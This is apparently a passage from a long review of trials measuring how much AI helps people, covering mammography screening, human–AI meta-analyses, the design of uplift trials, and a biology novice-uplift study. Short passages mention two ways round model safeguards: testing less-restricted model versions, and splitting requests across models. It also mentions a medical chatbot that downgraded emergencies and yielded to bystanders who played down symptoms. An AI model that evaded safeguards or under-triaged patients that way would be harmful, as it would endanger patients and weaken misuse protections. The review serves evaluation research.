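In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists did get better results with AI than without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI system scored each scan for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The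 system also marked suspicious areas for them. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the system as Transpara 1.7.0.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group also had less reading to do.

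The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but did not establish a reduction. The rates and group sizes imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Most of the improvement in the detection rate thus came from finding more cancers at screening, with only a small part from the drop in interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the two-year period, and others might never have caused harm.

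The trial had no group in which the AI read scans alone, so it shows an uplift for the screening service but not whether the radiologists improved on the AI's judgement or sometimes overruled it wrongly. It also tested older technology than the chatbot studies did, a specialized image-reading system. The women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and recruitment ended about a week after ChatGPT's release.

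### Results across hundreds of experiments

Meta-analyses combine many such studies by converting their results to a common scale, such as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that one group's average is half a standard deviation higher than the other's.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI systems that were not generative. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better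 at knowing when to trust the AI, as in the bird experiment.

The same team has since built a meta-analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to find papers and extract results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). However, only 171 of the effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone, so the evidence of uplift is much broader than that of lost performance. The pipeline may also have made mistakes that the team missed, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

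In both analyses, uplift was greater when the AI alone outperformed people alone. In the earlier one, these were also the cases where people with AI fell furthest short of the AI alone. If that pattern holds, better models will help people more, but people will use a smaller share of what the models can do. A biology trial would fit this pattern if novices with AI outperformed novices without it but scored below the model alone.

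### What seems to decide whether people and AI do better together

One important factor is how the AI receives the problem. The mammography system received the whole scan directly. ChatBench users had a complete question on screen but had to reword it, and the medical participants had to decide which details of a story mattered. People gained least from AI in the medical trial, where they had the most to convey. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause, but transcripts from both chatbot studies show that users left out information when they described the problem.

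The user's ability to check the answer also matters. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice with explanations and could not ask questions. People with the advice were less accurate than people alone on every item the AI got wrong. Conversation gives users a chance to notice and correct a mistake, although the medical trial shows that they may fail to do so when they know little about the subject.

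Dividing the work can avoid some of these problems. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The mammography trial partly did this, with the AI sorting the scans and radiologists making the diagnosis. Online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants. Both chatbot studies recruited online workers, so they may understate what people with a strong reason to succeed would achieve. These comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work or recruit specialists also tend to differ in other ways.

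The chatbot results all concern models from 2024. Newer models know more medicine and may be better at asking for missing details, but Bean and colleagues caution that higher benchmark scores may not improve results for users. Newer products can give poor advice even when the user didn't cause the error. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. For more than half of emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or family in the scenario played down the symptoms.

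## How an uplift trial is designed and where it can go wrong

Some of the differences between the experiments above come from design choices, such as whether the control group could search the internet. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues asked their 16 interviewees what makes these choices hard. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology, with samples ranging from under 20 to nearly 5,000 people and a median of 110. Three of the studies will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons, so some of this experience is hard to find elsewhere. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, although AI companies run such trials too.

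The interviews revealed nine challenges. In the table, "familiar" means trials in other fields have the same problem and standard remedies mostly work. "Partly new" means standard remedies fall short, and "new" means other fields offer little precedent.

| Challenge | Specific to language models? | Main remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some of the ways to reach a goal | Familiar | Shared task libraries |
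| Everyday tools already contain AI, which blurs the comparison | Partly new | Agreed conventions for control groups |
| The people of interest are hard to recruit | Familiar | Studies of staged product launches |
| Skill with AI varies and keeps growing | Partly new | Training, and sorting people by skill |
| The model changes during the study | New | Fixed model snapshots |
| The control group gets AI, or help from people who have it | Partly new | Blocking, monitoring and separation |
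| Participants know they have AI | Partly new | Statistical analysis afterwards |
| Secrecy limits what researchers can report | Familiar | Advisory boards and tiered access |
| Results may not apply to other models or later years | Familiar | Clear conventions and fuller documentation |

Kelly and colleagues address the same problems with 33 guidelines for running a trial well, based on five principles. The outcomes should measure the ability of interest (construct validity), and any difference in them should be caused by access to AI (internal validity). The results should apply to other people, tasks and settings (external validity), the statistical evidence should be strong enough (statistical conclusion validity), and outsiders should be able to check the work (transparency, repeatability and verification). The first four principles come from a standard textbook framework for experiments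 and the fifth from the open-science movement. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow the guidelines turn out better.

### The question and the tasks

The design of an uplift trial depends on the decision its result will inform. A trial measures only how much a model helps its users now. One interviewee complained that people confuse this with how much the model will help in a few years, when users are better at using AI. A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about the later effect.

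A small trial that finds no significant uplift has not ruled one out. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns against reading such results as proof of safety. Researchers who want to offer reassurance should state in advance the smallest uplift that would worry them and recruit enough people to exclude it. If that threshold is 10 percentage points, an estimate of 2 points with a confidence interval from −8 to 12 would not be reassuring, because the interval includes uplifts above 10 points.

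The tasks then have to stand in for the activity that people hope for or fear. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory and list five properties of a good task, in order of importance:

- It is safe, even if a beginner makes any likely mistake.
- It is "resolving", meaning that few or no people can complete it without AI.
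- It represents something that the people of concern would actually do, with equipment they could get.
- It splits into segments that a participant can attempt even after failing the one before.
- Researchers can score it objectively, for example by measuring a sample.

These properties conflict. Researchers can't safely use the most representative tasks in biology, so they use harmless substitutes. The pilot's task, getting bacteria to produce a protein, left little room to measure a benefit from AI because most volunteers without AI managed it, although staff had helped those who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making tasks harder with time limits or mislabelled samples, but every added obstacle makes the task less like the real activity.

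Researchers also have to pick one route to a goal that people could reach in many ways. One interviewee noted that finding no uplift on that route doesn't show whether there is uplift on the others. On the other hand, the Frontier Model Forum notes that a trial provides a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find alone. Success rates in trials may therefore overstate what people could do outside them.

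Interviewees proposed that organisations share the cost of building libraries of standard tasks. Standard tasks would make trials easier to compare. But participants could find published tasks online, and researchers can't safely publish the most sensitive ones.

### Participants and their skill with AI

Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit the people they worry about, so they recruit students or professionals, who have different motives. A bonus for success would make participants try harder, but it would also give the control group a reason to cheat by secretly using AI. Zhang and colleagues relied on weak incentives to discourage cheating. Most of the people doing their written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus, so they had little to gain from it, but they may also have had less reason to persist than someone with a goal of their own.

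Even lawful professions can be hard to study. One interviewee recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. When a company launches a product in stages, researchers can run a cheaper study by comparing people who already have the product with people still waiting for it. This comparison works only if the order of the launch is unrelated to users' ability, and it suits office software much better than dangerous laboratory work.

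Participants also differ in how well they use AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can select participants by skill or train them. Hong and colleagues gave everyone in the laboratory trial four hours of training, including people later assigned to the control group. If they had trained only the AI group, they couldn't have separated the effect of the model from that of the training.

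Four hours of training is a compromise, because longer training would better show what skilled users could do later but would be less representative of what ordinary novices can do now. Researchers could report results separately for people with low and high skill, but Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself. Researchers also need to report when the trial took place and how well participants could use AI, because the public's skill keeps growing after the trial ends.

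### Keeping the control group free of AI

Researchers call it contamination when people in the control group of an uplift trial use AI, which they can often do by opening a chatbot on their phones. One interviewee expected this kind of cheating to be "much more salient" than in drug trials, because the control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug.

Contamination usually makes the uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose 12% of people succeed without AI and 27% with it. If a tenth of the control group secretly use AI and benefit as much as the AI group, the control group's success rate becomes 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 27% = 13.5%, and the measured uplift falls from 15 points to 13.5. In a safety trial, this makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

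Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops that blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, and kept the two groups in separate rooms. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasionally using AI to help with the study. Zhang and colleagues had participants switch to a search tab without AI summaries and logged every use of AI on their own platform, but they could not rule out use elsewhere. Surveys probably miss some cheating too. Interviewees suggested an "amnesty" after the trial, in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty.

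Removing the cheaters from the results would make the two groups no longer comparable, because the cheaters may be the most ambitious participants or the ones who struggled most. Kelly and colleagues therefore want the main result to be the intent-to-treat effect, which counts everyone in their assigned group. Researchers can then estimate the effect on people who followed their assignment by dividing the measured uplift by the difference in AI use between the groups. In the example, everyone in the AI group and 10% of the control group used AI, so the estimate is 13.5 ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 15 points. This estimate is correct only if researchers know how many people cheated and if assignment affected results only through AI use.

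Cheating is hardest to prevent in long, realistic trials. Participants have little chance to cheat during a supervised one-hour test, but during an eight-week project they go home every evening and can use AI there unsupervised. Strictly blocking AI also makes the control group less realistic, because fewer and fewer people work without AI as search engines and office programs add AI features. Researchers could leave those features on, but they would then be measuring what a chatbot adds to the AI people already have. Conventions for control groups would at least make clear which comparison a study used.

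### Assigning people to groups

Random assignment can leave small groups unbalanced by chance. Kelly and colleagues recommend measuring participants' AI skill and subject knowledge beforehand and randomizing within bands of similar people. For trials with fewer than 500 participants, they also advise assigning people in small blocks, which keeps the numbers in the two groups close. Staff who recruit participants should not know the next assignment, or they might steer promising people towards one group.

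People can also pass on what they learned from AI to classmates or colleagues in the control group. Researchers can prevent much of this by assigning whole classes or teams to one group or the other, but people in the same team tend to get similar results, so each extra member adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between teams. With teams of 20 and a ρ of 0.05, a trial needs almost twice as many people as one that assigns individuals.

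### When the model changes during the trial

The only challenge that Paskov and colleagues consider specific to language models is that the system being tested can change during a trial. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer can change a chatbot's model, safety filters or tools without telling anyone. One interviewee planned a cybersecurity study around models that could run code and install software. The models then began refusing more requests, and the team could no longer use the earlier version.

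If the AI product is updated during a trial, the damage to the results depends on who gets the update and when. If everyone in the AI group switches on the same day, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but it measures the effect of a product that changed during the trial. If people start at different times, or only some receive the update, members of the same group have received different treatments.

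Interviewees wanted developers to guarantee access to a model snapshot for the length of a study, with an identifier for the model and its settings, because outside researchers cannot arrange this alone. However, a snapshot goes out of date while the trial runs. Hong and colleagues added new models as companies released them, so participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only days before. Adding models mid-trial is closer to what a real user would do, but nobody can attribute the result to one model.

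Researchers also have to decide how readily the model should refuse requests. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing versions with fewer restrictions, because a determined attacker might get around the usual restrictions. Such a trial estimates what the model could contribute if its safeguards failed, and probably overstates what the public version would give an ordinary user.

### What counts as success, and how many people it takes

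The most meaningful outcome is usually whether someone finished the whole task. It is also expensive to study if few people finish. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a standard formula for comparing two success rates. For 90% power and a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for an improvement, it becomes:

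n per group ≈ 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The terms in square brackets reflect how much results vary by chance. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The 8.57 is (1.645 + 1.282)². A result must lie 1.645 standard errors above zero to pass the test, and the true effect must lie another 1.282 standard errors above that for 90% of trials to pass.

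The first row of the table below uses the success rates assumed in planning the laboratory trial, which give 8.57 × (0.153 + 0.241) / 0.216², or about 72 people per group. The second row uses the rates that experts and forecasters predicted for the trial. The third uses the control group's actual success rate of 6.6% and assumes that AI doubles it.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group | Needed under the stricter 0.5% test | Power with 55 per group |
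|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 | 141 | 82% |
| 12% | 27% | 115 | 225 | 65% |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 350 | about 680 | 32% |

The last column shows the power of a trial with 110 participants, the median in the interview study, split into two equal groups. A trial of that size would miss a doubling from 6.6% about two times in three. Many of the 16 studies may have used outcomes that need fewer participants, such as scores or times, so most of them were not necessarily too small.

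When AI doubles the success rate, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 8.57 × (3/p₁ − 5). Detecting a doubling takes about 86 people per group if 20% succeed without AI, 214 if 10% do, and more than 2,500 if 1% do. But if AI raised the rate from 2% to 25%, about 34 people per group would be enough. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can do without AI, but such a task is a good choice only if many people can do it with AI.

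The formula is approximate, and Gan advises using it when each group is expected to have at least five successes and five failures. It also assumes that planners know the success rates, which the trial is meant to measure. A team that recruited 72 people per group based on the first row would have only about 38% power if the success rates in the third row were correct. Contamination also increases the number of people needed. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the control group cheated, the requirement would rise from 115 per group to about 148.

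The stricter test in the table follows Kelly and colleagues, who recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI instead of the usual 0.05. (The column assumes a two-sided test, which can also detect harm.) A lower threshold reduces false alarms, which is a sensible aim in a young field where analysts have many ways to get a striking result. But in a safety trial, missing a real danger may be worse than a false alarm, and Gan notes that researchers sometimes relax the threshold when a missed effect is the greater concern. A strict threshold is therefore more appropriate for testing a company's claim that its model raises productivity than its claim that the model is harmless.

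Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and laboratory work vary so much that uplift studies should drop formal hypothesis testing and instead record in detail where participants succeed and fail. Such a record can reveal problems that a success rate doesn't show. In an early version of the pilot, for instance, the AI kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. But with five people in each group, a detailed record can't show whether the AI group did better because of the AI or because its members happened to be more capable.

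### Measuring partial progress

Researchers can learn more from the same number of people by recording how far each one got. Hong and colleagues set a milestone for every task. In cell culture, the milestone was moving growing cells to fresh dishes once with over 70% of them alive, while success required three rounds in a row with more of them alive. If 40% of the control group and 55% of the AI group reached a milestone, a trial would need about 186 people per group to detect the difference. That is roughly half as many as it would need to detect the doubling from 6.6%, even though the relative effect in this example is smaller.

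Researchers can also divide a task into ordered steps and estimate how much AI raises the odds of getting further. They usually use a model in which AI multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step. If AI helps people start a task but not finish it, a single average will not show this.

Comparing only the people who reach a later step creates another problem. Suppose AI helps weaker participants complete the first step. The AI group then has more weak participants at the second step than the control group does, so AI may appear to make people worse at that step. Researchers can avoid this by including everyone they originally assigned to each group when they compare results at each step. They can also give everyone working materials at the start of each segment, as Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest, but the trial then no longer tests whether a person can use the product of one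 step in the next.

The larger drawback of measuring partial progress is that the result is harder to interpret. A person who completes most of the steps towards making a virus has not made one, and the missing step may be the one that stops nearly everybody. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible, especially if they have more time, but a trial that stops before they finish can't confirm it. Partial progress is therefore better evidence that AI helps people with these steps than of how much danger it adds.

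### Participants who know they have AI

An uplift trial can't give its control group a placebo, as a drug trial can, so participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how they work. Participants with AI may try harder because they think the researchers expect them to do well. Those without it may get discouraged, which would exaggerate the measured uplift, or work harder to prove that they don't need AI, which would reduce it. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger.

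Kelly and colleagues recommend giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group, and recording how long people actively work. The shared interface removes differences caused by better software, and the time records help detect differences in effort, but participants can still tell whether they have the AI. The only remedy the interview study lists for this problem is statistical analysis after the trial, which can't reliably separate what the model contributed from the effect of the confidence it gave people. A trial that compared two unnamed chatbots could hide the assignment much better, but it would measure the difference between the chatbots rather than the total uplift.

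How much this matters depends on what researchers want to measure. People who use AI in daily life also know they are using it, so their expectations are part of the effect when a trial is meant to predict what happens when people get a model. Those expectations distort the result if researchers want to isolate the quality of the model's advice.

Graders are easier to blind than participants. In the laboratory trial, two couriers who had no part in grading collected samples under coded names and mixed the groups together, so that the staff measuring them couldn't tell who had used AI. Counting living cells also leaves little room for opinion. Essays and plans are harder to grade blind, because a grader may recognize a chatbot's style even without a name. Kelly and colleagues recommend grading in random order and checking that different graders give similar scores.

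### Analysis and reporting

When a trial measures many outcomes, some will look impressive by chance. If researchers test ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and AI affects none of them, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to name one main outcome and publish their analysis plan before collecting data. Plans sometimes have to change. Hong and colleagues replaced their planned test, which becomes unreliable when successes are few, with an exact test. The change gives little cause for suspicion because they made it before learning who had been in which group, so they did not know which group it would favour.

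Readers need to know how an uplift trial was run to judge its result, but developers often summarize trials in a few lines of a model card, the document that accompanies a new model. "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" one interviewee asked. Kelly and colleagues distinguish four levels of openness: disclosing what was done, sharing data and materials, having an independent party verify them, and having others repeat the analysis or the trial. Stronger claims should meet higher levels.

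In biology, publishing a detailed account of how AI helped novices might also help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers of disclosure, with the public seeing only part of the results. Interviewees also suggested outside advisory boards. The laboratory trial had a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks and approved publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board but no authority over the trial's design. An advisory board can reassure the public that someone has checked the sensitive details, but outside scientists still can't check them themselves.

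## A computer-based biology trial with novices

In 2025, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, ran an uplift trial on biology tasks that people could do entirely at a computer. Zhang and colleagues published the results in February 2026. The trial had 57 participants, allowed up to 13 hours for the longest task, and let those working with AI choose among several leading models. Some earlier trials on biological risk had tested a single model with 8 to 10 participants.

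### Participants and tasks

Participants counted as novices if they reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The trial had two cohorts with different designs.

The first cohort had ten people, mostly without scientific training, who had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. This design compared each person with themselves, so differences in ability largely cancelled out. The second cohort had 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, usually on one long task.

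| Task set | Content | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in handling pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | DNA sequences, protocols, figures and literature | 28 | 1.5 hours |
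| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research questions with up to five parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Programming tasks, such as controlling simulated lab robots | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A six-part design exercise | 1 | 13 hours |

The ten people in the first cohort did the first six sets, and the programmers did the last two. Everyone could search the internet. When working with AI, participants could also use Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models, as well as Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

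### How much the AI helped

Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after a statistical adjustment for variability. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio of 17% to 5% is about 3.4, and the difference is about 12 percentage points. If accuracy without AI was exactly 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to accuracy with AI of 12% to 27%. The mistake has spread to other work, including the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, which reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate.

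People with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets. The next table gives average scores for three tasks where AI helped a lot and the one where it didn't. "Fragment" is an ABC-Bench task about DNA fragments.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points |
| Fragment | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points |
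| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points |

The scores on the first two tests look low partly because participants got no credit for a nearly correct selection of statements. Random guessing would get a list of four statements right about 6% of the time and a list of five about 3%, so novices without AI did little better than chance on the VCT. The researchers also counted how many statements a participant would have had to add or remove to reach the correct answer, and participants with AI needed fewer changes at every checkpoint.

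The 61-point difference on the Fragment task is only a rough estimate, because only about 15 people did the task. On another ABC-Bench task, nobody in either group scored any points, so AI made no measurable difference.

On Long-Form Virology, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI didn't help because they gave all participants the scientific paper behind the exercise, with two of the 13 hours to study it. Participants therefore didn't have to find the key information, which AI might have done for them. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody did the exercise without the paper. If it is right, a single good document can remove most of a model's advantage. With about 15 participants, the trial could also easily have missed a moderate uplift. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions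 for the last section, so they had to grade people on seven criteria instead of ten.

### Comparison with experts and with models alone

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. They scored 27.7% on the VCT, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 31.0%. Experts did better on the molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for the novices.

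However, the novices could spend up to 90 minutes on each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and couldn't use language models. Novices with both AI and extra time can therefore outperform experts with neither, but the comparison doesn't show how experts would have done with the same tools and time.

The best standalone model usually outscored the novices who were using AI. Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception:

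| Task set | Novices with AI | Best model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% |

This comparison is a little unfair to the novices, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the scores. A novice choosing among several chatbots could not know which would do best. On the pathogen test, novices with AI scored about the same as the models' average of 41.1%. Their shortfall on other tests may therefore come partly from using a weaker model and partly from misusing a good one.

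Zhang and colleagues take the exception as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin. The set had only 18 questions, with one participant for each, and 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in eight to one in two. Some participants had also found questions from this set online, which may have raised the score.

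### What the checkpoints and notes revealed

The half-hourly records show how performance changed during the work, which a benchmark score or a final answer would not. On most task sets, including World Class Biology and the pathogen test, people with AI improved as they worked, while the scores of people without it hardly changed. Long-Form Virology was again the main exception, where the AI group's scores fell slightly over time.

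People with AI were also more confident at every checkpoint. Participants in both conditions were overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, people with AI scored about 45% on average and people without it about 35%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

AI could still have increased the number of confident mistakes, because people using it claimed near-total confidence much more often. Suppose people were fully confident in 60 of 100 answers with AI and 20 of 100 without it. If we treat each answer as either right or wrong, the accuracies above would give about 33 fully confident mistakes with AI and 13 without it. In a laboratory, someone who is sure of a wrong answer may act on it instead of looking for help.

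Participants also wrote notes about how they had worked. A language model, without information on who had used AI, labelled the notes for behaviours such as asking for a direct answer or checking a claim. According to these labels, 81% of participants with AI asked a model for the answer at least once, 83% tried to verify a model's output, and 52% were unsure which of several models' answers to trust. In one VCT task, Claude and Gemini gave conflicting answers about whether water was suitable for a step, so the participant looked for outside evidence. Another participant got past difficult moments on the pathogen test by "relying on the model or just moving on".

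The percentages are only approximate. Zhang and colleagues present them as shares of the 57 participants, but the figures for the AI condition match whole-number counts out of 77, so the analysis probably counted some people more than once. The labelling was also unreliable in places. It recorded a language model refusal for 22% of control participants, who weren't supposed to be using a language model.

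Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices trusted the models too little, which would help explain why the models did better alone. But the trial didn't randomly assign participants to defer. They may have deferred most when several models agreed, and models that agree are probably more often right. If so, deferring more on the other questions would have helped less than the correlation suggests.

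The notes also show that participants with AI more often found and fixed a mistake that would have changed the outcome, such as a wrong step in a protocol. They did not explain their own reasoning or do independent research significantly more often. Zhang and colleagues infer that correcting errors may account for more of the improvement than explanations do, even though participants most often named explanations as the most useful kind of help and only 12% named spotting errors.

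That inference is tentative. The estimated increase in major corrections was 37 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 67. Yet only 17% of participants with AI and 10% of those without it had at least one major correction recorded in the labels. A 37-point increase is hard to reconcile with such low rates, even allowing for the statistical adjustment. Researchers could test the idea directly by giving some participants a model that only answers questions and others a model that also checks their drafts.

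### Weaknesses in the design

The largest weakness is that most of the results come from a small number of people. The first cohort's six task sets called for about 390 answers, all from the same ten people. These answers can show fairly well how AI helped those ten across different questions, but they are much weaker evidence about novices in general. Some participants in both cohorts had also tested language models or written prompts before, so they may have got more out of the models than ordinary beginners would. At least one participant had some laboratory experience, since a note on a LAB-Bench task mentions "past wet lab work".

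Participants in the first cohort could also predict their condition, because they picked tasks from a shared list that gave their starting condition and then switched each time. Someone who knew the next task would be without AI could have put in less effort or chosen a different task. Alternating can also make the uplift look too small if people learn biology from a model and then apply that knowledge to their next task without AI. Randomly assigning each person's tasks to conditions would have prevented the first problem but not the second.

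As in other uplift trials, participants knew when they had AI, but the staff who collected the data did not see any results until the end and had answer keys only for the two public task sets. Partway through the trial, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the researchers made it available to participants. Only 11% used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. Some LAB-Bench questions were also available online, and the researchers relied on participants not to look up the answers.

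### Criticism of the trial

The blog post *Novice Uplift?*, which its author drafted with the help of chatbots, criticizes the trial for trying to do too much with too few people. It also argues that the fourfold improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy rose from 5% to only 17%. Zhang and colleagues do not appear to have replied. Their expert scores partly answer the point about accuracy, since the VCT questions are so hard that even competent virologists average 22%. But a novice who gets most answers wrong would still be an unreliable guide to real laboratory work, whatever experts score.

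The post also argues that Long-Form Virology was the only task with clear potential for misuse and gave the least clear result. Zhang and colleagues report that about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, but the post finds this unsurprising because most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger them. It also objects that the researchers justified offering several models by warning that attackers might combine them, but did not examine whether participants split their requests across models.

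The post's author would have preferred each person to try the same question first without AI and then with it, as half of the ChatBench participants did. This design would remove differences between questions as well as between people. But it would also mix the effect of AI with the benefit of a second attempt, so the trial would need another group that tried each question twice without AI.

All the outcomes were answers to benchmark questions or computer exercises, so *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the trial a "human benchmark study". The trial shows how much AI raises people's scores on these tests, which is closer to real use than the score of a model working alone, but it cannot show whether those people could then carry out the work. The comparable trial in a physical laboratory found no significant uplift in completing the main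 tasks.

The result may still be relevant to laboratory work. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that manual techniques take days or weeks to learn, while learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. Tests such as the VCT concern troubleshooting, so the trial may have measured help with some of the knowledge that takes longest to acquire. *From Protocol to Pipette* points out that researchers have hardly studied the case where a novice uses AI to plan an experiment that trained staff or an automated laboratory then carry out. The novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less in that case.

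### The case for longer, interactive trials

Zhang and colleagues conclude that evaluators need sustained, interactive trials alongside benchmarks. Their evidence for interactive testing is fairly good. The best standalone model scored more than twice as high on the molecular biology test as on Humanity's Last Exam, but novices with AI scored about the same on both. Someone who had seen only the models' scores would have expected the novices to do much better on the molecular biology test. They also couldn't have known from those scores that access to AI made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology.

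For the VCT, however, the benchmark results had correctly indicated that AI could help novices. In early 2025, o3 outscored most virologists, and novices who could use o3 and similar models then outscored the virologists' average too. The human trial was more useful for measuring how much AI helped and finding where novices failed to benefit than for discovering that AI could help at all.

The evidence for sustained testing is weaker. Everyone had generous time limits, and no group was limited to brief AI use, so the trial cannot show how much of the uplift a shorter trial would have missed. The improvement between checkpoints suggests that a single question to a model would have missed some of it. But Scale Labs, the company's research arm, exaggerates in its summary by saying that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. The Fragment task, with a five-hour limit, had a very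 large gap, but the 13-hour exercise had none. These results support sessions of one to six hours better than sessions of 13. Randomly assigning people different time limits, or different numbers of messages, would test the value of sustained testing directly.

The trial also provides no direct evidence about how uplift changes between model generations. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models handle poor prompts better, so the uplift on the same tasks could now be larger.

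## An eight-week laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site tested what novices could do in a laboratory, rather than what they could work out at a computer, as Zhang and colleagues did. It gave 153 people eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The AI group was no more likely to complete the main tasks. Some commentators saw this as proof that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough.

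### Participants and tasks

Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biology or a related field. Nobody had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total, and agreed not to study the tasks at home.

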